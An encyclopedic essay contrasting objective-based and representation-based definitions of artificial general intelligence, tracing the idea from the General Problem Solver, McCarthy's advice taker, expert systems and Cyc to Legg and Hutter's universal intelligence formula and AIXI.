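# Defining artificial general intelligence by objectives or by learned representations

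## What makes an AI system general rather than narrow

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with broad ability, usually compared with a human's. A narrow AI system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks but cannot apply that ability to others. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins cannot prepare a tax return. *Artificial general intelligence*, an undated overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, acknowledges that there is no agreed test for when a machine has become general. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that with its new model, Astra, AGI might have arrived or be close. That month the science journalist George Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

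Much of the dispute is about the word "general", which researchers define in two ways. Under the objective-based definition, a system is general to the degree that it can achieve many different goals in many settings. Under the representation-based definition, it is general to the degree that one learned internal encoding can be used for many tasks with little extra training. People who argue about AGI seldom use these names, and some use both definitions in the same paper. The names are still useful because the same system is sometimes general under one definition and narrow under the other.

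### What each definition measures

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known wording of the objective-based definition. After reviewing definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and others, they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula. An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. Many of the older definitions listed faculties such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out. On their account, intelligence is the effect of such faculties, and a machine might get the same effect from faculties that no human has.

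Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, reviewed nine formulations of AGI and related ideas in the Google DeepMind paper *Position* (2023) and reached the same conclusion. They argued that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, because capability is easier to measure and matters more for a machine's effects on the world. They added in a footnote that research into the inner workings of trained models might one day provide measures of process that a future definition could use.

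The representation-based definition, which grew out of the study of how machines encode their input, has no comparable one-sentence statement. A representation is the internal encoding of its input that a system computes and uses to produce its output. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) gives the example of face photographs. A computer receives each photograph as a long list of pixel values, from which hair colour is hard to extract. Recoding each photograph as a short list of attributes, such as hair colour and eye colour, makes a large collection easy to search.

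Engineers used to design an encoding of the input data by hand for each application. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) argued for learning encodings from data instead, and gave a reason to expect one encoding to serve many tasks. Data have underlying causes (in a photograph, the object, the light and the camera angle), and different tasks depend on overlapping subsets of those causes. A system that has learned to separate them for one task has therefore already learned part of what the next task requires. Let φ(x) be the encoding of an input x. The answer on task t is then hₜ(φ(x)), where hₜ is a small add-on for that task alone. By the representation-based definition, a system is more general the more tasks a single φ can serve and the less training each hₜ needs.

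### How systems learn

Most current systems acquire their encodings through training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model step by step to improve a measured quantity. This quantity, called the training objective, might be accuracy at predicting the next word of a text.

Researchers call it transfer when learning one task improves or speeds up performance on another. *Learning Shared Representations in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a small example, in which software agents learned several navigation tasks in a building of rooms and narrow hallways. The features the tasks shared encoded how to get efficiently from room to room. On ten new tasks, agents that started with those features needed fewer samples to perform well.

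Pretraining is a first, broad stage of training designed to produce transfer, after which engineers adapt the model to particular tasks. A model might learn to recognise objects in still images and then, with a little more training, activities in videos. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model pretrained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The data usually come without labels, because labelling costs money. Self-supervised learning avoids the need for labels by taking the correct answers from the data. For example, a model can be trained to predict the hidden word in "I like ___ sprouts", using the original sentence to check its answer.

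In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, winning a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best guess is two, which is right 81 percent of the time. A learning agent that isn't told about the bias discovers it from the coins and the payments, and changes its guess.

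### Three meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" is ambiguous in this debate. It can mean the quantity that training improves, the task that a user sets, or the goal that a system acts to achieve. For example, a travel firm might connect a language model to a booking site. The model's training objective was to predict the next word. A customer sets it the task of finding a cheap train on Friday. The goal it acts to achieve is a state of the world in which the customer has a booked seat, and it may take a dozen actions on the site to get there. Without the connection, the same model would only return text, and it would be much less clear that it had a goal of this third kind.

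The objective-based definition depends only on the user's task and the goal behind the system's actions. One training objective can underlie many different tasks and goals. Bommasani and colleagues call the pretraining task a surrogate, often just a means to an end, and point to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that performed passably on many tasks it was not explicitly trained for. So a language model is not narrow simply because it was trained to predict words. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers word prediction a special training task because doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world.

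Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction because training increases the same reward that the agent pursues. Legg and Hutter make the same point. Their agent has a fixed goal, to collect reward, just as a dog in training may only ever want treats. But the environment determines what earns the reward, which could be winning a game or solving a puzzle, so the goal is flexible in a broader sense.

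### Breadth and level of performance

How many things a system can do is a separate matter from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, Musser observes, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate and yet general. Morris and colleagues build their scheme on this separation. Performance, in their terms, is how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen threshold. The chess program Stockfish lands in the cell for superhuman narrow AI. ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, lands in "Emerging AGI", which means that over a wide range of non-physical tasks it was equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. (The calculator sits in a bottom row for things that are not AI at all, so the rows do not measure skill alone.)

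Their scheme allows only two values for breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five grades, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Grades describe breadth better, because a program that plays three board games is broader than one that plays only chess, even if nobody would call it general.

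A single score for generality can easily mix breadth and skill together again. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, begin by defining generality as average performance over a collection of tasks. For a finite collection that is

G = Σ Q(t) · f(t),

where f(t) is the system's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q(t) is the weight of that task. Now compare a system that is perfect on half the tasks and useless on the rest with one that gets half marks on everything. With equal weights both score 0.5. Dhar and colleagues see a related difficulty and turn to the curve that shows how success falls as tasks get harder. A general system, on this refined measure, succeeds on the easy tasks and then declines cleanly, while a specialised one has its successes scattered along the scale. One result is that a feeble system can count as highly general so long as its few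 successes are all on the easy tasks. That will seem wrong to anyone who expects "general" to imply "capable", but it is what separating the two ideas requires.

Most definitions of AGI require both versatility and proficiency. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires those of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on this scale. It received no points for storing new long-term memories and full marks for mathematics, so further gains in mathematics could not have raised its total. The list of abilities and their weights are choices, however. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the scheme of Morris and colleagues, found that existing tests still did not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

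### Four systems under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to four simplified systems, leaving skill aside.

| System | Many goals in many settings? | One learned encoding for many tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | No. It plays chess. | No. Any encoding it has serves chess alone. |
| One learning algorithm, trained from scratch on each of fifty games | Yes, across those games, if the algorithm is the system; no, if each trained copy is. | No. Each copy builds its own encoding and hands nothing on. |
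| A next-word predictor | Yes, for tasks that a user can put into words; doubtful for goals that need action. | Yes. The same trained model translates, summarises and answers questions. |
| A switchboard that sends each request to one of a thousand specialist programs | Yes, as far as the thousand programs reach. | No. The programs share nothing except the switchboard. |

Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is clearly narrow. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. They rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, takes the action that looks best 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner can benefit from simple regularities in almost any environment.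 It deserves much less credit under the representation-based definition, because it stores each observation separately and nothing it learns about one helps with another.

Whether the fifty game-players count as general depends on what one means by "the system". Bommasani and colleagues describe how many AI applications came to share first a learning algorithm, then a network architecture, and finally the trained model itself. The fifty game-players share the algorithm, and perhaps the architecture, but not a trained model. Someone who cares about goals can reasonably call that algorithm general, since it will learn whichever game comes next. Morris and colleagues are stricter. They classify AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose one algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, as narrow AI.

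The next-word predictor comes closest to satisfying both definitions, but it may lack real understanding because it doesn't act. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) cites an argument by Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston that real understanding needs a loop between acting and sensing, which passive generative AI lacks. Connecting a model to tools, as the travel firm did, gives it a rough version of this loop.

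The definitions disagree most sharply about a system assembled from many narrow abilities. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph, criticises definitions based on breadth of task because a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting them. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* similarly objects that accounts based on achieving goals do not specify what internal organisation makes success intelligent rather than accidental or physically wasteful. Legg and Hutter consider the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They write that they "simply do not care" how an agent succeeds, provided that it really does so across a huge range of environments. They do object to small collections of abilities, because a computer with separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns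 and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless for anything else.

Both replies depend on how wide the range of tasks is. If the switchboard receives a request that none of its thousand programs can handle, it fails, and that failure also lowers its score under the objective-based definition if the "wide range" includes unfamiliar tasks. Morris and colleagues do include them, by counting the ability to learn new skills among the tasks that a general system must perform. François Chollet makes the efficiency with which a system acquires skills a separate, third criterion. Kriuk goes further and calls any system narrow if a human has to change it whenever circumstances change. He includes most foundation models because people must prompt or retrain them. That seems too strict about prompting, since a human expert also needs to be told what the job is.

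### Whether the two kinds of breadth go together

The switchboard has breadth of goals without breadth of representation, but the reverse also occurs. Bengio and colleagues describe SENNA, a program that used shared representations to tag parts of speech, pick out names, parse sentences and do a few other kinds of language analysis. It could not do other language tasks, such as writing a letter.

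Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluation needs to consider only breadth of performance, using a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares for a fixed list, handball and badminton, and builds a robot that fails at polo. Another assumes that a single store of "athletic intelligence" underlies all three sports, and fails because, Dhar and colleagues assert, no such store could reconcile the sports' demands. The third aims for good average performance and succeeds, but by their own description this robot learns a representation that transfers flexibly across all three sports. The example therefore doesn't show that breadth can be built without a shared representation, only that it can be measured without examining a system's internals.

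Whether a system that achieves many goals also has a broad learned representation depends on the tasks as much as on the machine. If Bengio and colleagues are right that different tasks draw on the same underlying causes, a builder who keeps adding goals will at some point find it more efficient to share one encoding than to add another specialist, and systems that achieve more goals will tend to have broader representations. If tasks overlap less than that, a machine could achieve a very wide range of goals with little shared among its parts. AI researchers have been testing this, often without meaning to, since the 1950s, and the first programs they called general had no learned representation at all.

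## General problem solvers and hand-coded common sense, 1956–1991

On 9 August 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, one from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had built it, and all its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom's (1992) review of Newell's career, the three had little interest in continuing to build a separate program for each task and wanted a single system that would model human behaviour across many domains. They started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957.

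### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then analysed the transcripts. Their subjects often compared where they were with where they wanted to be and picked a step that would close the gap. This became means-ends analysis, the main method of the General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS represents a problem as a current state, a goal and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. It finds the differences between the state and the goal, then selects an operator that reduces the most important one. If the operator cannot be applied yet, GPS makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and applies the same method to it.

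In one small puzzle, a monkey stands at the door of a room, with bananas hanging out of reach from the middle of the ceiling and a box by the window. Before GPS can start, a person has to supply a table like this one, with the most important difference at the top.

| Difference | Operator that reduces it | What must hold first |
|---|---|---|
| The monkey lacks the bananas | Grasp | The box is under the bananas and the monkey is on it |
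| The box is in the wrong place | Push the box | The monkey is on the floor beside the box |
| The monkey is too low | Climb | The monkey is on the floor beside the box |
| The monkey is in the wrong place | Walk | The monkey is on the floor |

The goal is for the monkey to have the bananas, so GPS selects "grasp". The monkey can't grasp them yet because the box is by the window and the monkey is on the floor. GPS ranks the box's position higher, so it makes moving the box the subgoal and selects "push". The monkey can't push the box from the door, so getting to the box becomes the next subgoal, which "walk" can achieve at once. GPS then returns to the earlier goals in turn, and the monkey walks to the window, pushes the box to the middle, climbs it and grasps the bananas.

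The ranking matters because if "too low" ranked above "box in the wrong place", the monkey would climb the box while it was still at the window. It would then be unable to push the box, and the table contains no operator for climbing down. Some of the intelligence in the solution therefore came from whoever wrote the table. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among GPS's weaknesses, because a programmer had to formulate each problem, and deciding which actions and aspects of a situation are relevant is a large part of solving it.

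Still, the procedure itself contains no reference to monkeys. Newell later called GPS the first program "to have pretensions to generality", because it kept its problem-solving machinery apart from the description of any particular task. Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS*, a book that grew out of a 1966 thesis, tested how far that separation could go. They gave the program eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals, symbolic integration, theorem proving in logic, parsing sentences, measuring water with jugs, continuing a series of letters, and a version of the monkey's problem. They tried to widen the range of tasks GPS could accept while holding its power steady, rather than make it solve harder problems, so they would have counted a twelfth kind of task as progress even if it was easy.

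Researchers had to encode the objects, operators, differences and ranking of differences by hand for each task. GPS carried nothing over from one task to the next, so solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help it with the water jugs. It also could not change the description it was given. One of the eleven tasks was to cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once, which is impossible. GPS could only try routes and fail. Leonhard Euler had proved the exercise impossible in 1736 by counting the bridges that touch each piece of land instead of considering routes.

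Ernst and Newell concluded that much of the difficulty of building a general program lay in its internal representation, which had to be flexible enough to express every task yet uniform enough for a few general methods to operate on it. Making the representation more flexible tended to make it less uniform, and vice versa.

The choice of description also affects what a solver could carry over to new problems. Suppose two players take turns drawing from the digits 1 to 9, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. If the digits are arranged in a magic square (2 9 4 in the top row, 7 5 3 in the middle, 6 1 8 at the bottom), the game becomes noughts and crosses, with the same moves and winning strategies. But thinking in rows and columns better prepares a player for a three-dimensional board, while thinking in sums better prepares them for a game with other numbers and another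 total.

### McCarthy's shared facts

John McCarthy, a computer scientist who later founded Stanford's AI laboratory, thought that generality had to come from a program's knowledge. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), written for a December 1958 conference, proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program has the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk within a home and drive within a county. It also has a few general rules about going from place to place. It deduces that the man should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

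GPS could have found the same plan, but the two programs differ in what they could reuse. McCarthy required that every premise, apart from the goal and the man's current position, be something that a person competent at finding his way around would already have in memory, so nobody would write a table specifically for the airport problem. The same facts could also be used to plan a trip to the dentist or to explain why the car was not in the garage.

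McCarthy wanted programs that would eventually learn from experience as well as people do. But he argued that a program could learn something only if "it must first be capable of being told it". Arthur Samuel's draughts program could already adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, but it could not discover an abstract principle of play because it had no way to represent one. R. M. Friedberg had a computer learn by making random changes to its own programs. This could in principle produce any behaviour, but the computer learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy thought this was because a small change in a program's text seldom produces a small, sensible change in its behaviour, whereas a small change in beliefs often does.

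For McCarthy, progress meant that people could improve a program by telling it something, without knowing more about its inner workings than they need to know about a person's to instruct them. This is close to the representation-based definition, because one store of knowledge serves many tasks. However, people would have to write that store, at least at first, instead of the program learning it from data. Learning encodings from data became the main approach decades later.

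*Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture McCarthy gave in 1971 but wrote up only in 1986, explains why he thought GPS had failed to be general. He argued that most problems do not take the form of transforming one expression into another, and that most of the knowledge needed to solve them does not fit into rules for such transformations. He credited GPS with being the first system to separate goals and subgoals from the subject matter. But a fact can serve purposes that nobody had in mind when writing it down. For example, a robot can use the fact that colliding objects make a noise to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to conclude from silence that two cars missed each other.

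### Why facts were hard to add

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, commenting on the 1958 paper at the conference, said that it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and objected to its use of the word "at". McCarthy's program used the rule that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. But a man is "at" his desk in the sense of being near it, and the rule fails for nearness, because a long enough chain of things near each other can connect two things that are far apart.

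A worse problem appeared when McCarthy and others tried to describe actions. Take a robot that can move blocks and paint them, and write result(e, s) for the situation that follows when event e happens in situation s. Two facts seem to be enough: after the robot moves a block to a place, the block is at that place (provided that it isn't too heavy and nothing is in the way), and after the robot paints a block a colour, the block has that colour. Now let the robot paint a block red and then move it. From these two facts, the program cannot deduce that the block is still red, because the fact about moving covers only location. Someone has to add

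colour(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = colour(y, s),

which means that moving block x to place l leaves the colour of every block y as it was. Someone must also add that painting leaves locations alone, that moving one block leaves the others in place, and that painting one block does not recolour the rest. That makes four extra statements for two actions and two properties. In general the number grows roughly as the number of actions times the number of properties. With fifty actions and forty properties it is about two thousand, and anyone who then wants the robot to reason about temperature must go back and write fifty more. McCarthy named this the frame problem. It is especially damaging to a shared database, whose whole purpose is that people can keep adding to it.

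In the late 1970s logicians found a partial solution, called nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a program may draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it when it learns more. The long list is replaced by a few statements such as "a thing stays where it is unless something abnormal happens to its location", together with a rule to assume no abnormalities beyond those that follow from the known facts. The same method handles exceptions, which no one can list completely in advance. For example, birds fly, but penguins, dead birds and birds whose feet are set in concrete do not.

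McCarthy reported in 1986 that a general database of common sense "still seems elusive". Whenever he chose a set of axioms, he could think of a situation in which they failed. Even "the book is on the table" becomes uncertain in a spacecraft. He concluded that there is no most general context in which to state such things once and for all. He persisted with logic partly because he saw no better option, and wrote that he might be discouraged if people using other methods were "having significant success in achieving generality". Some colleagues thought that a mind might store only examples and extend them by similarity, and McCarthy wished them luck in working out the mechanism.

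### Expert systems and Cyc

By the mid-1970s much of the field had stopped pursuing broad ability. Newell (1983), a self-confessed partisan, describes two shifts in his history *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. The early programs had each performed one difficult task, but from about 1965 researchers turned to common sense, which they studied on toy problems such as the monkey and the bananas. Around 1975 they turned to real problems and to expert systems, which hold a large amount of hand-coded knowledge about one domain. Many researchers had come to believe that the essence of intelligence was such knowledge rather than search.

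Part of the technique came from the GPS work. Newell and Simon had found that they could describe their subjects' choices well with separate if-then rules, each applying whenever its condition holds. Newell lectured on such rules at Stanford in 1967. Laird and Rosenbloom report that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum attended and adopted the format for DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. R1, another descendant of this work, worked out computer configurations at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was among the first AI systems in daily commercial use.

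Researchers now judged a program by whether it could match a specialist. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues had eight experts on meningitis rate the treatments that the Stanford program MYCIN and several human prescribers had chosen for ten patients. The experts judged 65 percent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, while the five members of the medical faculty scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. This was hardly a step towards generality on the objective-based definition, but the project did not require one. Engineers did reuse the rule-applying machinery, which companies sold as an empty "shell" to fill with rules for another domain. But MYCIN's rules about infections were no help in configuring a computer, so only the procedure was shared, as when one learning algorithm is trained afresh on each of fifty games.

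McCarthy thought the knowledge in expert systems was shallow even within their domains. MYCIN had many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill, but it could not represent bacteria as organisms that grow inside the body, or represent any process that unfolds in time. His clearest example is canning. A sealed container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead, and heat kills bacteria, so a person concludes that heating a sealed can will sterilise it. A system like MYCIN can apply the definition only to bacteria it has names for, one at a time. Newell was less inclined to see expert systems as a revolution. He observed that search kept reappearing in them, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in.

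Feigenbaum, who had done as much as anyone to establish expert systems, came to agree that they lacked general knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), he and Douglas Lenat argued that expertise comes mainly from specific knowledge, but that people who meet something unexpected use more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a remote subject. An expert system can do neither, so it fails abruptly at the edge of its domain. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed writing down what everybody knows. Encyclopedias omit most of this because readers already know it, for example that nobody can be in two places at once or that people stop buying things after they die.

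Lenat had begun this in 1984 with a project called Cyc. He and Feigenbaum expected hand-coding to be only the first stage. Once the database was broad enough, they expected Cyc to understand ordinary text and learn mostly by reading, with people helping when it got stuck. If the plan was working, each new fact would take less effort to add than the last.

Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements over nearly four decades. Its builders ran into McCarthy's difficulty about context, so they gave up on a single consistent body of fact and divided the database into many "microtheories" that each hold under their own assumptions. Cyc never took over learning by reading on the scale that Lenat had planned. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, kept employing people to write knowledge by hand and sold the system for particular uses in business and government. It kept most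 of the database private and published few results on shared tests, so it is hard to tell how much common sense Cyc acquired. It seems clear, though, that Cyc did not become the shared foundation for other AI programs that McCarthy had wanted.

### Brooks's objection

The volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that included *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* also carried an attack on the whole approach by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks complained that researchers gave a program the banana puzzle as a short description containing only the relevant facts, never as a photograph of the room. He thought that producing such a description from raw sensation was most of the work. Evolution had taken far longer to produce creatures that could see and move than to get from them to human reasoning, which suggested to him that perception and movement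 were the hard part.

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) proposed building complete robots out of layers, each of which connects sensing directly to action. The lowest layer of an early robot kept it from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places, overriding the wandering when necessary. The layers had no central model of the room to consult. The robot used "the world as its own model" and looked again when it needed information. Brooks reported a series of such robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. He judged progress by whether a machine could cope in surroundings nobody had simplified for it, and whether engineers could add one ability at a time without breaking the others.

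These robots were robust, but under either definition they were not very general. Each could do only a few things, and an engineer had to design a new layer for each new ability. In a reply in the same volume, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that a surprising amount of skilled activity needs no concepts, but argued that a creature can get only so far without them. A creature with the concept of a cup can apply what it learns about one cup to others that look quite different. William Rapaport's course notes on the paper, *Brooks*, list several things that require concepts and therefore representations, including memory, reasoning and the advice-taking that McCarthy had wanted in 1958.

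*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that borrows Brooks's title, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him as "advocating absolutely no representation". He was objecting to the traditional kind, an objective inventory of separate things in the world that a program stores regardless of how it got the information. This narrower claim is more plausible, and it allows for encodings that a system forms through its own contact with the world.

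Oren Etzioni accepted the demand for complete agents in real environments but disputed the need for robots. In *Intelligence without Robots* he pointed out that operating systems and databases are also real environments, because people use them for their own purposes and do not simplify them for AI research. Experiments in them also cost far less than experiments with machinery. A program that finds and manages a user's files has goals and can fail at them, even though it has no body.

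## The term AGI and its definition by goals, 1997–2011

Most AI researchers in the 1990s worked on particular applications. Ben Goertzel, who had broader aims, told Musser that colleagues regarded anyone who spoke of making a machine truly think as "a nutcase". In the following decade, he and a few like-minded researchers named their work "artificial general intelligence" and organised a field around it, unaware that someone else had already used the term in a paper about war.

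### How AGI got its name

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, feared that self-copying factories would let a country double its arsenal so quickly that a rival starting slightly later could not catch up. He thought advanced AI would create the same danger by removing people from production and combat, because earlier arms races had been slowed by people getting tired, making mistakes and resisting being sent into senseless wars.

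Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and take over from people in almost any industrial or military operation that needs a human mind. This definition combines ideas that later writers separated. The general knowledge is close to what the representation-based definition requires, since a single body of knowledge would serve for both running a mine and planning a battle. The ability to take over from people concerns the goals a system can achieve. Gubrud gave priority to use. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in such jobs.

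The phrase did not catch on until others thought of it independently. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had previously worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he liked the alternatives less. One was "strong AI", which Ray Kurzweil was using and which implied that everyone else's systems were weak. That term also already referred to a philosophical thesis, discussed by John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

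The word "general" also recalled psychology's g factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the common factor statisticians extract from those correlations. But Goertzel thought "general" was misleading in one respect, because every real system will be better at some problems than others.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the mid-2000s, distinguished the field from "run-of-the-mill" AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. About forty researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and a series of conferences began in 2008. Pei Wang, one of the organisers, writes in an online introduction also called *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that many of them regarded AGI as simply the original AI. They had added the "G" to distinguish it from the problem-specific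 work that had come to be called AI.

### The universal intelligence formula

The new name made clear what these researchers were reacting against, but they did not agree on a definition of AGI. Legg was by then working with Marcus Hutter, and in 2007 they turned the idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
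| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment |
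| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Σ | The sum over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (the Greek letter is upsilon) |

Goals have no symbol because each environment sets a goal through the rewards it gives. Legg and Hutter limited total reward to 1 because they did not want a definition with an adjustable setting for how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the explorer overtakes it after turn 640, so which is better depends on how much one values later rewards. With the total limited, each environment determines how much of its reward is available early and how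 much late.

The weights are needed because a finite total can't be divided into equal shares among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward Occam's razor.

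A sensible choice can still turn out badly. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the man shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. An environment with a special rule for round thirteen generally needs a longer program than the same game without it, so it gets less weight. Agents that make reasonable bets therefore do better overall.

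Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist gets 0.5 in A and 0.6 in each of the others.

Specialist: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.5

Generalist: 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.475

The specialist scores higher because the environment it has mastered has more weight than the other two together. Deep Blue gets no such benefit because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to write down, which gives chess a tiny weight.

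The formula ranks simple learners more intuitively. In one environment, an agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. A learner that keeps statistics only on its latest observation and action cannot discover this, but one that keeps them for the last two steps can. Another environment, a playground slide, requires an agent to look two steps ahead. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down and receives sixteen times as much. Each improvement lets a learner exploit regularities that its predecessor missed, so its score generally rises. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, so they thought some learning algorithms might score about as well.

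### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises Υ is called AIXI. Hutter had described it in 2000, and he and Legg derived Υ from his theory of it, which is why AIXI scores highest. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones more weight. After each step it discards or downgrades the hypotheses that fit badly with what it has seen. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and results under the remaining hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

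In a simplified example, AIXI has two buttons and only three hypotheses. The simplest, with weight 1/2, is that the left button always gives a reward. The second, with weight 1/4, is that the right button always does, and the third, with weight 1/8, is that the right button does every other time. AIXI presses left because the first hypothesis outweighs the other two combined. If it gets no reward, that hypothesis is ruled out, and AIXI switches permanently to the right button. It doesn't have to be programmed specifically for buttons, since the same procedure would apply to chess or a maze.

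### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take fifty in another. Defining K therefore requires choosing a reference machine, a particular universal computer with its own language.

The choice of machine can greatly affect the weights in Υ, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. A translator program lets one machine run programs written for another, so the shortest descriptions on the two machines differ in length by at most the length of a translator. A hundred bits more or fewer are negligible for a file that needs a million, but in Υ the length is an exponent, so a hundred bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

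Far smaller changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose the programs for A, B and C are three, one and two bits long on another machine, so the weights become 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The specialist now scores 0.125 and the generalist 0.5125. Both agents behave as before in every environment, and no program's length has changed by more than two bits.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007, but expected that for highly intelligent agents, switching from one simple machine to another would have only a minor effect. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect could be severe. They constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed rule of behaviour, however foolish, and called the resulting set of initial weights a "dogmatic prior".

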